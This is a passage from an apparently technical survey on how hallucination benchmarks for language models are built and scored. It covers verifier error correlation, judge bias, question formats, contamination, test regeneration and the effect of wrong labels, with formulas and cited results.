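The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Across 15 models and five datasets, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. (Both methods read judgements from the models' internal activations instead of their written replies.)

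If two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives 9.8% as the share of false claims that both accept. Switching to a pair with a correlation of 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the original pair but improving one verifier, so that it accepts 15% of false claims, reduces it to 8.1%. Replacing a verifier with a more accurate one from the same family can therefore help as much as replacing it with one from another family that is only as accurate as the original. This comparison may make self-checking look better than it is, because both models judged claims that neither had written. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more closely correlated when one model judges another's output.

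Panels suffer from the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges, whose errors have an average correlation of φ, is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

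The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. By the same formula, if HaluCheck's three judges had this correlation, they would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

HaluCheck requires all its judges to agree, a rule that does better than a majority vote. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time and wrong on 29 of 319 items. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The items were sentences from a dataset on which people often disagree, so a panel checking a known edit against its original should make fewer shared mistakes.

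Several checkers can still find more faults than one. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models search a set of bioinformatics tasks for 24 defects that experts had already identified. The best model pinpointed 13, and the five together pinpointed 20. This supports rejecting or reviewing an item whenever any checker flags it, as HaluCheck in effect does. However, each extra checker may also raise more false alarms.

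Hallucination benchmarks themselves provide little evidence on whether a verifier favours text it wrote. PerHalluEval offers one small test, in which GPT-4o chose among false texts written by three models, including itself. It picked its own 31% of the time for questions and 30% for summaries, slightly less than an even share, and picked Gemini's most often. Because all the options were false, the test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would catch its own unintended errors.

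*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes how items were checked for FinED-Bench, a set of financial documents with planted errors. GPT-4o first checked that each error fit its context, and five experts then reviewed the remaining items to remove the models' "knowledge bias". For calculation errors, GPT-4o had to write out the formula instead of giving an opinion, so that the answer depended less on the model's judgement.

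A builder without experts can at least check a verifier for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two opposite claims separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one, and the builder can detect the error without knowing which claim is true. Benchmark items suit this test because they already pair a correct answer with a false one. HaluAgent could run its correct-answer check on both, and if a question has only one right answer, accepting both would reveal a mistake. In the tests on written replies, contradictions of this kind revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, after correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The method fails when a verifier accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, as a verifier that shares the generator's misconception would.

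## From stored items to test scores

Once the verifier has accepted an item, the builder decides how to ask a model the question and how to grade the reply. These choices can change a model's hallucination rate by more than the gap between two good models. The score may also be too high for a model that is related to the generator or was trained on the test.

### One item in three formats

The table shows how a question about Rembrandt's date of birth would look in each of C-FAITH's three formats. The false date in 1605 comes from C-FAITH, but those in 1608 and 1610 are only illustrative.

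| Format | What the model sees | How the reply is scored | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | When was Rembrandt born? | A judge model compares it with the recorded answer | 16,713 |
| Multiple choice | When was Rembrandt born? (A) 14 June 1605 (B) 3 May 1608 (C) 15 July 1606 (D) 9 October 1610 | Direct comparison with the recorded option | 10,563 |
| True or false | Rembrandt was born on 15 July 1606. (A second entry gives 14 June 1605.) | Direct comparison with the recorded label | 33,426 |

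Removing questions with near-identical false answers left the multiple-choice format with 6,150 fewer questions, a 37% reduction. The template shuffles the remaining options so that a model can't identify the correct answer by its position.

Question format had a large effect on the models tested, all of which are now old. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 25.17% on open questions and 10.40% on multiple choice.

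| Model | Open | Multiple choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.17% | 10.40% | 14.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.25% | 11.60% | 16.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 32.63% | 14.40% | 16.40% |
| GPT-4 | 43.43% | 22.58% | 22.85% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.69% | 19.30% | 28.25% |

Lucky guesses explain part of the difference. A model that guesses at random whenever it can't answer the open version will be wrong on three-quarters of those questions in multiple choice and half of them in true-or-false. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, this predicts rates of 42.5% and 28.3%. The observed true-or-false rate was almost exactly as predicted, but the multiple-choice rate was less than half the prediction. Seeing the options must have helped in some other way. The model may have recognised an answer that it couldn't produce unaided, or clues in the wording may have exposed the false ones. The multiple-choice questions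 may also have been easier, since they are a selection from the full set.

The question format can also change the ranking. LLaMA-3.1-70B came 14th of 16 on open questions but eighth on multiple choice, where it beat GPT-4.

In the true-or-false format, most models accepted false answers more often than they rejected correct ones. A benchmark should report both kinds of error, because a model can avoid either one by always giving the same reply. In PerHalluEval, which asks for a yes or no on each answer or summary, Qwen 2.5 7B caught 99.9% of the hallucinated summaries. Its combined score, the average of its success rates on false and correct summaries, was only 0.53, so it must have rejected about 94% of the correct summaries.

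C-FAITH reports two different hallucination rates for GPT-3.5 on open questions, 45.69% in the table that compares formats and 54.31% in the table that breaks the same results down by error type. The two figures sum to 100%, so one is probably the share of answers without a hallucination. The hallucination rate is almost certainly 54.31%, because averaging it with GPT-3.5's rates on the other two formats gives 45.20%, and the published overall rate is 45.19%. Qwen-2.5-14B also has two rates, 58.06% in one table and 41.94% in the other, but the lower one fits its overall rate better.

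The overall rates are slightly unreliable. Zhang and colleagues describe them as averages over the three formats, but most do not exactly match those averages. For example, ChatGLM-6B's three rates average 49.00%, but its published overall rate is 44.80%. Even a correct average would be hard to interpret, because the chance of guessing correctly differs between formats.

### Where a judge model enters

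Multiple-choice and true-or-false replies need only a simple comparison, but an open reply can be worded in many ways. C-FAITH uses GPT-4o to check whether each open reply conflicts with the recorded answer. If the recorded answer for Rembrandt's birth date is "15 July 1606", a reply of "1606" should pass and "1607" should fail. A reply that gives the right date but adds a false claim about his parents might also pass, because the recorded answer doesn't mention them.

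"I don't know" doesn't conflict with the recorded answer either, so a judge that followed this rule literally would not count it as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues deal with refusals explicitly in HalluLens. In its short-answer test, a judge model first decides whether the tested model refused to answer. If it did not, the judge marks the answer as correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and the last two count as hallucinations. The test reports the share of questions refused, the share of attempted answers that were hallucinated, and the share of all questions answered correctly. They are related as follows:

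correct = (1 − refused) × (1 − hallucinated when attempted)

| Model | Refused | Hallucinated when attempted | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% |
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.59% |

Llama has the lower hallucination rate, and GPT-4o gives more correct answers. Ranking the models by only one of these columns would hide the trade-off, and a model can lower its hallucination rate simply by refusing hard questions.

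Judges also make mistakes. The HalluLens judge, Llama-3.1-70B, was right about refusals 96.67% of the time and about correctness 95.56% of the time. If a judge wrongly marks a share e of both correct and hallucinated answers, a true hallucination rate h appears as

observed rate = e + (1 − 2e) × h

With e at 4.44%, a true rate of 10% is measured as 13.6%, while a true rate of 50% is still measured as 50%. Such errors make the best models look worse than they are and slightly narrow the gaps between models.

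Judging errors are a more serious problem when they differ between the models being tested. GPT-4o judged the answers to C-FAITH's open questions and was also one of the models tested. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families, after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI models scored answers from their own family 9 points higher on average than other answers (79.94 against 70.94), while the gap for DeepSeek models was only 0.85 points. But OpenAI's answers may have been better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that simple comparisons like this can confuse favouritism with quality.

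Favouritism is probably weaker when the judge checks facts. The judge in *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a Qwen model, judged factual answers from four models about equally well, with F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.85, and showed no sign of favouring its own. C-FAITH's judge has an even narrower task because it compares each reply with a recorded answer. GPT-4o came first in both formats without a judge and second on the open questions it judged, so its first place overall doesn't seem to depend on favouritism.

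### Models related to the generator

Qwen-2-72B-Instruct generated C-FAITH's questions and answers, and a later model from the same family, Qwen-2.5-72B, came third overall. It was only 1.5 percentage points ahead of DeepSeek-V2.5 in fourth place, so even a small advantage from its relation to the generator could have put it ahead. That advantage might come from similar wording or from facts that both Qwen models learned in training. The two models might also make the same errors, in which case the benchmark would mark Qwen-2.5-72B correct for repeating a wrong recorded answer.

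Qwen-2.5-72B ranked fourth on open questions, third on multiple choice and second on true-or-false. It ranked higher in the formats that show text written by an older model from the same family. This could reflect a family advantage, but the differences are small, and Qwen models may also just be good at Chinese. Zhang and colleagues used one generator and didn't control for this, so their results can't settle the question.

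Separating a family advantage from differences in question difficulty requires tests from at least two families of generator. Suppose a Qwen model gets 85% on questions written by Qwen and 75% on questions written by other models. The 10-point gap could come from favouritism or from Qwen's questions being easier. If unrelated models average 80% on Qwen's questions and 72% on the others, easier questions account for 8 of the 10 points, leaving 2 as a possible family advantage.

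Experiments with several generators have mostly found little advantage on average:

- *DevBench* (2026) had three models from different families write 684 programming tasks each. After accounting for the ability of the tested models and for differences between the generators' tasks, it found only a small family effect that was not statistically significant.
- *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compared tests of spotting anomalies in text, written by GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models. The average family advantage was close to zero, and no family came first on its own test.
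- Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had six to eight models write tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Family effects were usually modest, and some families did worse on their own questions.

A model can do much better or worse on tasks written by its own model family even when the average advantage across models is near zero. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents using software tools, the average advantage was half a percentage point. But glm-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, while claude-haiku-4.5 did 18.5 points worse on its own family's tasks. Leaving out each model's own-family tasks barely changed the overall ranking, but glm-5.1 no longer had a clear lead over the third-place model.

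The evidence for an advantage is stronger when a model takes a test that it wrote itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests and compared the results with benchmarks labelled by people. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models:

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on the human-labelled test

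The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 adds about 6 percentage points to a model's score.

Yuan and colleagues then separated three possible causes of the bias by letting a model supply only the wording, only the choice of questions or only the recorded answers. OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators in part of this experiment. Wrong recorded answers accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the answer tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, so its wrong answer matches the recorded one and counts as correct. This should matter less for C-FAITH, because the generator takes its answers from documents and human auditors found few of them wrong.

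The bias can grow when the same model also judges the replies. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When each model both wrote the texts and judged the translations, the difference rose to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. The team chose languages in which the models write repetitively, and expects less bias in widely used ones.

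C-FAITH avoids this combination because Qwen wrote the questions and GPT-4o judged the replies. In HalluLens's short-answer test, however, Llama-3.1-70B wrote the questions and the recorded answers, judged the replies, and was one of the models tested. It had the second-lowest hallucination rate, after the larger Llama-3.1-405B. Both models refused more than half the questions, which may explain their low rates, but the design can't rule out favouritism.

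Bang and colleagues did check for this problem in another part of HalluLens, which uses questions about invented businesses, events and products. Mistral Nemo was least likely to be fooled by names it had generated itself, but Llama-3.1-405B did worse on its own names than on those from other models. The team therefore rotated the work among three models from different companies, with two generating names and the third combining them. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as one of the three did not change the ranking of the tested models.

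Yuan and colleagues also reduced bias by mixing generators. With other corrections in place, self-bias was 0.031 when they simply combined tests from three models and 0.008 when they combined tests from seven. Their full method uses about 30% more tokens. A builder who wants to keep one generator could have a model from another family write a few hundred extra questions from the same documents, then check whether models from the generator's family score worse on them, relative to other models, than on the original questions.

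### Contamination and knowledge of the source

A closed-book test gives the model no source passage, because it is meant to measure what the model learned in training, such as when Rembrandt was born. If the training data included the test item itself, the model is contaminated. It may have memorised the recorded answer without learning much else about Rembrandt, so its score would overstate its knowledge of the subject.

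For this reason, training a model on Chinese Wikipedia or Baidu Baike doesn't invalidate C-FAITH, just as training it on Wikipedia doesn't invalidate the recall tests of Bang and colleagues.

C-FAITH's own entries may end up in the training data of later models, because Zhang and colleagues have made the benchmark public. The 16 models they tested were almost certainly too old to have been trained on it. Because the three formats share their questions and answers, a leak of one can compromise the others. For example, a model that has memorised the open question about Rembrandt can also answer the multiple-choice and true-or-false versions.

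A builder can check for contamination by writing new questions about the same documents. If a model gets 90% of the published questions right and 70% of equally difficult new ones, it has probably memorised part of the test. If it gets 90% of both, its score probably reflects knowledge of the material. Harder new questions would also lower the score, so the comparison should include a model trained before the original questions were published, to show whether the two sets differ in difficulty.

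Contamination can also distort comparisons between automatic benchmarks and older ones. Yuan and colleagues found that some models did relatively badly on nearly all the model-written tests. They traced this to contamination of the human-labelled benchmarks, which had inflated those models' scores on them and made their results on the new tests look poor by comparison.

A model can answer a faithfulness question correctly without using the passage if it learned the answer in training. New questions about equally familiar facts don't solve this. The builder needs either a document that can't have been in the model's training data or a passage altered to contradict what the model learned.

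### Regenerating the test

To avoid contamination, the short-answer test in HalluLens draws new questions for each evaluation from 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages:

1. A program sorts the pages into ten groups by how central they are in Wikipedia's network of links. Central pages tend to cover well-known subjects, which models find easier.
2. It picks 500 pages at random from each group, and one section from each page.
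3. Llama-3.1-70B writes a question about the section. In a separate step it answers the question from the text.
4. If the text doesn't answer the question, the model writes another. The pipeline also removes questions whose answers are longer than ten words.

The result is 5,000 questions with recorded answers. Human annotators checked 250 of these answers against the source text and judged 97.2% of them correct.

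Bang and colleagues ran the whole process three times. The standard deviation of a model's hallucination rate across the three versions averaged 1.01 percentage points, and the other two measures varied less. That is close to the roughly 0.9 points that the random choice of questions would produce by itself, given how many questions each model attempted. Sorting pages by difficulty therefore seems to keep the versions comparable.

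These results show that the scores are stable, but they don't directly test whether regeneration protects against contamination. That would require training a model on one version and testing it on the next. Regeneration probably offers some protection. If the ten groups are equal in size, only about one page in nine would appear in two successive versions, and the pipeline would often choose a different section or fact from a repeated page. But Bang and colleagues go too far in calling the test "ungameable". The pipeline is public, so a developer could generate thousands of practice questions and train a model on them. The model would learn real facts about the selected pages, but its score would no longer represent its knowledge of subjects outside them.

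PerHalluEval offers weaker evidence. Hosseini and colleagues call it dynamic because their pipeline can generate new false answers on demand, but they report results for only one version. The benchmark's questions and correct answers come from PQuAD, a published Persian dataset. A model that had memorised PQuAD could still recognise the correct answers, no matter how often the pipeline replaced the false ones.

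Quality control is another obstacle. The human labelling of PerHalluEval took 24,000 judgements, and a new version of the same size would need as many again or go without the human check. HalluLens avoids this work by checking only a sample, but the 97.2% accuracy of its recorded answers applies to the version sampled. A different generator or a new subject could produce more errors.

Bang and colleagues regenerate only their tests of recall. To test faithfulness to a supplied text, they use existing benchmarks, most of which are fixed, because a model grading the answers might misread the text.

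Regeneration also makes small differences between scores harder to interpret. With a standard deviation of 1.01 points, two runs of the same model on different versions could easily differ by up to 2.8 points. If a new model scores 2 points higher than the old one, but on a new version, its developer can't tell whether the model is better or the questions were easier. Testing both models on the same version removes most of this uncertainty, and averaging over several versions reduces it.

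Even this assumes that the rest of the process stays the same. Bang and colleagues suggest that developers can use whichever edition of Wikipedia suits their model's training data, but models tested on different editions will have taken different tests. Replacing the generator may matter more. Zheng and colleagues ranked the same models using tests from different generators, and the agreement with a reference ranking varied sharply from one subject to another. Anyone who changes a benchmark's generator or judge therefore has to retest some older models on the new version to connect the two sets of scores. This works only while those models remain available, and companies often withdraw old models.

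## Where wrong labels come from and how they distort results

Every score on a hallucination benchmark comes from comparing a verdict or a reply with a recorded label. If the label is wrong, a detector can be scored as wrong for a correct verdict, or as correct for making the same mistake as whoever assigned the label. How much the results are distorted therefore depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the detector tends to make the same mistakes as the labelers.

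### Kinds of wrong label

An answer labeled false may be true. Suppose the correct answer to a question about Muhammad's move to Medina is 622, and a generator offers "year 1 of the Islamic calendar" as the false answer. Both are right, so a detector that correctly classifies the second answer as true will lose a point. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, has a rule that equivalent dates in the two calendars do not count as hallucinations. Its builders wrote the false options by hand and checked that none was a valid alternative to the correct one.

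The answer recorded as correct may be wrong. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, had GPT-4 check answers to NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films. GPT-4 marked 12% of the recorded answers as hallucinated, but only 8% of ChatGPT's answers. Friel and Sanyal then found that many questions had no answer in the plot summary that was supposed to contain it. The 12% comes from GPT-4 rather than human reviewers, but they thought the problem serious enough to leave the dataset out of their benchmark.

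The recorded answer may be right but leave out other acceptable answers or wordings. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) counted a reply as hallucinated unless it contained the recorded answer. One question asks which of the Amazon queen Hippolyte's possessions Hercules had to obtain. The recorded answer is "Magical Girdle", so the rule marked "the girdle of Hippolyte" as a hallucination. The rule also missed a bad reply. When asked which British prime minister was the first Earl of Stockton, the model just repeated the question, but the rule did not mark this as a hallucination because "Earl of Stockton" was one of the accepted answers. These were the only two mistakes in 100 replies checked by hand, so even a crude rule can work well when the answers are short names.

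A pipeline can correctly label an answer as false but record the wrong error type. For example, if a generator answers the Zilpo Road question with "Interstate 64" and the pipeline records a fabrication, the type is wrong because Interstate 64 is a real road. HaluAgent's type labels were its weakest labels, but type labels can be reliable. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026), which covers false statements about videos, reports an audit in which 98.75% of the type labels were correct, including 93% for the least reliable of the eight types.

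Whether some labels are correct depends on the rule the builder chooses. Suppose a reply names the right highway but gives the wrong year for its opening. *HalluTruthQA-4K* labels the whole reply as hallucinated. *HalluScore* (2026), another question-answering benchmark, assesses such replies separately as "partial hallucinations". It also treats hallucinations as only one kind of error, so a reply can be incorrect without being hallucinated.

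### How many labels are wrong

Nobody seems to have published a count of the wrong labels in HaluEval's generated items. Li and colleagues say only that the items' quality is limited by how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions. The closest evidence comes from PerHalluEval (Hosseini and colleagues), where a majority of annotators rejected 4.3% of the "false" answers to questions. HaluEval's share is probably higher, because it used an older model and asked for answers that were merely too general or too specific.

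The broadest audit covers tests for fact-checking models, which decide whether a document supports a statement. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,749 items from 14 published test sets. Four models judged each item, and three prompted checks assessed the reasoning of any model that disagreed with the recorded label. If the reasoning passed all three checks, two of the authors reviewed the item. They reviewed 344 items, spending about four minutes on each.

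| Reviewers' conclusion | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Recorded label right, model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

When a model argued coherently against a label, it was clearly wrong only a fifth of the time. In one ambiguous item, the correct label depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. A model that knew the nickname accepted the statement, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname might reasonably reject it.

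Most of the problems were in "unsupported" labels. After the review, the number of clear items labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose from 872 to 897. Part of this imbalance may come from the screening, since models that accept statements too readily would mostly disagree with "unsupported" labels. The number of problems found is also a minimum, because nobody reviewed the items on which all four models agreed with the label.

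Human annotators also miss errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 1,650 examples from DeFacto, a human-labelled dataset. A model suggested errors the annotators might have missed, and people reviewed the suggestions. The number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Before this correction, a detector would have lost credit for finding any of the 504 missing errors.

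Labels from an automatic checker can be much worse. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 alarms that a checker raised on answers about European heart guidelines. Only 284 (47%) were true hallucinations, and 235 (39%) were the checker's own mistakes. The other 87 reflected differences between sources or between versions. Of the items flagged in all four arms of the experiment, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

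### Correct answers that say too much

Many benchmarks of natural hallucinations get their labels by comparing a model's reply with a short recorded answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show that this comparison can use either of two rules:

- Faithfulness to the reference: the reply is hallucinated if any of its claims does not follow from the recorded answer.
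- Factual correctness: the reply is hallucinated if any of its claims contradicts the recorded answer, or if any specific detail in it is false.

One of their questions is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the recorded answer is "Melbourne". The table shows both rules applied to four possible replies.

| Reply | Faithfulness to the reference | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
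| Sydney | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |

The rules differ only on the last reply, which is right and adds a true detail. Chatbots write replies like this all the time.

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered each question. An annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking up details that the dataset's reference answer didn't cover, and found 401 hallucinated. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the 900 answers, and the two annotators' labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

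Seven judge models then labelled the same answers under each rule. The table gives the errors of four of them, measured against the first annotator's labels and summed across the three answering models.

| Judge | Rule in the prompt | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
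| GPT-5-mini | Faithfulness | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | Factual correctness | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | 216 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B | Factual correctness | 26 | 260 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the correct answers. It was arguably following the prompt, which told it to ignore outside knowledge and flag any claim that the recorded answer did not support. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same prompt less strictly. A builder therefore can't assume that a more capable judge produces more suitable labels. But a weak judge may be unable to apply the better rule. When asked about factual correctness, Llama-3-8B missed 65% of the real hallucinations, even though it handled simple test cases correctly.

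The factual correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, which might have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short version of that prompt and a long version of the faithfulness prompt, and tested all four on GPT-5-mini. The factual prompts gave kappas of 0.71 (short) and 0.74 (long), and the faithfulness prompts gave 0.41 (short) and 0.31 (long), so the improvement came from the rule.

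Another experiment shows that the extra details caused more than half of the false alarms. The team took 140 answers that both annotators had considered free of hallucination and had a model cut each one down to its core answer without changing the remaining words. In the 138 cases where this worked, the average length fell from 48 words to 16. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini had flagged 52.9% of the full answers, but it flagged only 23.2% of the shortened ones.

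Older labelling methods had similar problems. A model trained to test whether one text follows from another flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers. Scores based on shared words or similar meaning, which many detector papers use to create labels, had kappas below 0.5 even with the most favourable cut-off.

The exact figures may not carry over to other benchmarks. The answers came from small models, and a length limit cut off 258 of the answers mid-text. Longer answers were also harder to label. The three judges that agreed most with the annotator gave a different label on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers and 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones.

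Document-based benchmarks can have the same flaw. PsiloQA's labelling prompt applies the faithfulness rule to answers from models that were not given the Wikipedia passage. A passage covers more than a one-word reference, so the prompt should flag fewer true details. C-FAITH's judge checks for conflicts with the recorded answer, which is closer to checking factual correctness. The faithfulness rule is right when the model has the document and is supposed to answer only from it.

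### Random errors and shared errors

The effect of wrong labels on a detector's score depends on which labels are wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested this on TRIVIA+, their benchmark of 3,224 answers to questions with supplied documents. They scored five detectors against human labels for faithfulness, then against deliberately worse labels.

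In the simplest case, a random 15% of the labels are flipped. A detector then gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. If a is the detector's true accuracy and n is the share of wrong labels, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n

provided that the detector is no more likely to err on the mislabelled items than on the others. (Chen and colleagues do not give this formula, but their results allow a test of it.)

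The zero-shot judge is a model that gets instructions but no examples. The few-shot judge gets the same prompt plus three examples that the judge had previously got wrong. The optimised judge uses a version of that prompt rewritten by an automatic tool. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several answers to the same question. The fine-tuned detector is a small Mistral model trained on labelled answers.

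| Detector | Accuracy on human labels | Predicted with 15% random flips | Measured with 15% random flips | Measured on a model judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 75.7% | 68.0% | 57.8% | 74.7% |
| Zero-shot judge | 74.9% | 67.4% | 66.4% | not reported |
| Few-shot judge | 73.8% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuned detector | 72.7% | 65.9% | 60.5% | 68.5% |
| Optimised judge | 71.8% | 65.3% | 64.8% | 91.3% |

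The formula is within about a point of the measured figure for all three prompted judges, but SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector both fell much further than it predicts. These two give each answer a score, and Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised F1. If they chose it again for the noisy labels, the detectors' verdicts will have changed as well as the labels, which would explain the extra loss.

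The last column shows the results when a model judge supplied the labels. Only 74.9% of its labels matched the human ones, so about 25% were wrong, more than in the random test. With that much independent noise, the few-shot judge should have scored about 62%, but it scored 93.0%, 19 points above its true accuracy.

This happened because the labeller and the detector were almost the same. The labeller has the same accuracy as the zero-shot judge and appears to be that judge, which would also explain why the table has no score for it. The few-shot judge adds only three examples to the same prompt, so it tends to make the same mistakes, and the benchmark counts those mistakes as correct.

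A more general formula covers both cases. Let s be the share of the wrong labels that the detector repeats. On those items it gains credit that it doesn't deserve, and on the other wrong labels it loses credit that it does deserve. So

measured accuracy = a + ns − n(1 − s) = a + n(2s − 1)

When errors are independent, s equals the detector's usual error rate, 1 − a, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The score is too high whenever the detector repeats more than half of the wrong labels. The published accuracies imply that the few-shot judge repeated 88% of the wrong labels and the optimised judge 89%. If their cut-offs stayed the same, SelfCheckGPT repeated about 48% and the fine-tuned detector about 42%, so their scores were slightly too low.

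Human labelling errors lowered the few-shot judge's score less than random flips did. Chen and colleagues made two more sets of labels with 15% noise by substituting labels from annotators who had disagreed with the final decision. The judge scored 71.6% on one set and 68.4% on the other, both below its true accuracy. The team suggests that these errors fall on hard cases, where detectors are often wrong too.

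A builder who knows the noise rate might try to correct a score by solving the first formula for the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − n) / (1 − 2n)

For the few-shot judge with random flips, this gives 72.3%, close to the true 73.8%. With the model judge's labels it gives 136%, which is impossible. An impossible result shows that the detector and the labels share errors. But a plausible result doesn't prove that their errors are independent.

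The formulas also imply that if 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 95%, and a detector can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned detector was 99.6% accurate on HaluEval. If 4.3% of the answers HaluEval labels false are acceptable, as in PerHalluEval before the human check, then about 2% of all HaluEval's labels are wrong. The detector disagreed with only 0.4% of the labels, so it would have matched at least four-fifths of the wrong ones, which would mean it was recognising something other than whether the answers were false.

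Wrong labels did less harm in training than in testing. Training on the noisy labels lowered the fine-tuned detector's F1 on human labels from 0.663 to 0.631–0.643. The few-shot and optimised judges, which use only a handful of examples, barely changed.

### When wrong labels reverse a ranking

Random noise shrinks the gap between two detectors but doesn't favour either. If a fraction n of the labels is randomly wrong, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2n, so with 15% noise a lead of 2 points becomes 1.4. The detectors change order only by chance, which becomes more likely as the gap shrinks. If two detectors differ by 2 points in true accuracy and disagree on 20% of items, the worse one will come out ahead on a 1,000-item test about 8% of the time with perfect labels and about 16% of the time with 15% noise. Compensating for this noise would take about twice as many items.

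Shared errors can reverse a ranking on a test of any size. If detector A is truly better than detector B, B will appear better when

2n(s_B − s_A) > a_A − a_B

With 5% noise, A's 2-point lead over B disappears if the share of wrong labels that B repeats is over 20 percentage points higher than A's. With 10% noise, a 10-point difference is enough. In TRIVIA+, an extreme case, SelfCheckGPT was 3.9 points more accurate than the optimised judge on human labels but appeared 16.6 points less accurate on the model judge's labels.

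Seo, Han and colleagues found a smaller change when they corrected or removed the faulty labels in their fact-checking items. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second to fifth among nine models. Its F1 (averaged over both labels) rose from 73.4 to 81.2, while the F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. The correction may have favoured models like o1, because reviewers only checked labels that conflicted with the answers of large general-purpose models. The team left the four models used for this screening out of the ranking, but two were from OpenAI and may tend to give the same answers as o1.

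Wrong labels can also change how the answering models rank, because a labeller may wrongly flag one model's answers more often than another's. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compares automatic labels with reference labels on news summaries. By the reference labels, the error rate was 9.6% for Llama-2-13B and 13.5% for Mistral-7B. An automatic checker put them at 25.4% and 19.5%, which reverses the order. A labeller can also hide differences between models. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the three answering models had hallucination rates of 38%, 45% and 51% according to the annotator, but the model that tests whether one text follows from another put all three between 95% and 96%.

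### How large an audit has to be

Wrong labels can change the measured gap between two detectors by at most twice the share of labels that are wrong, and only when one detector matches every wrong label and the other matches none. If a benchmark's builder can show that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, then wrong labels cannot account for a gap of more than 2 points, though the random choice of questions still could.

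People usually check a random sample to show that the noise rate is low. If they find no errors in m items, the noise rate is below roughly 3/m with 95% confidence. For each error they find, they must check more items to establish the same limit. The table gives the exact sample sizes.

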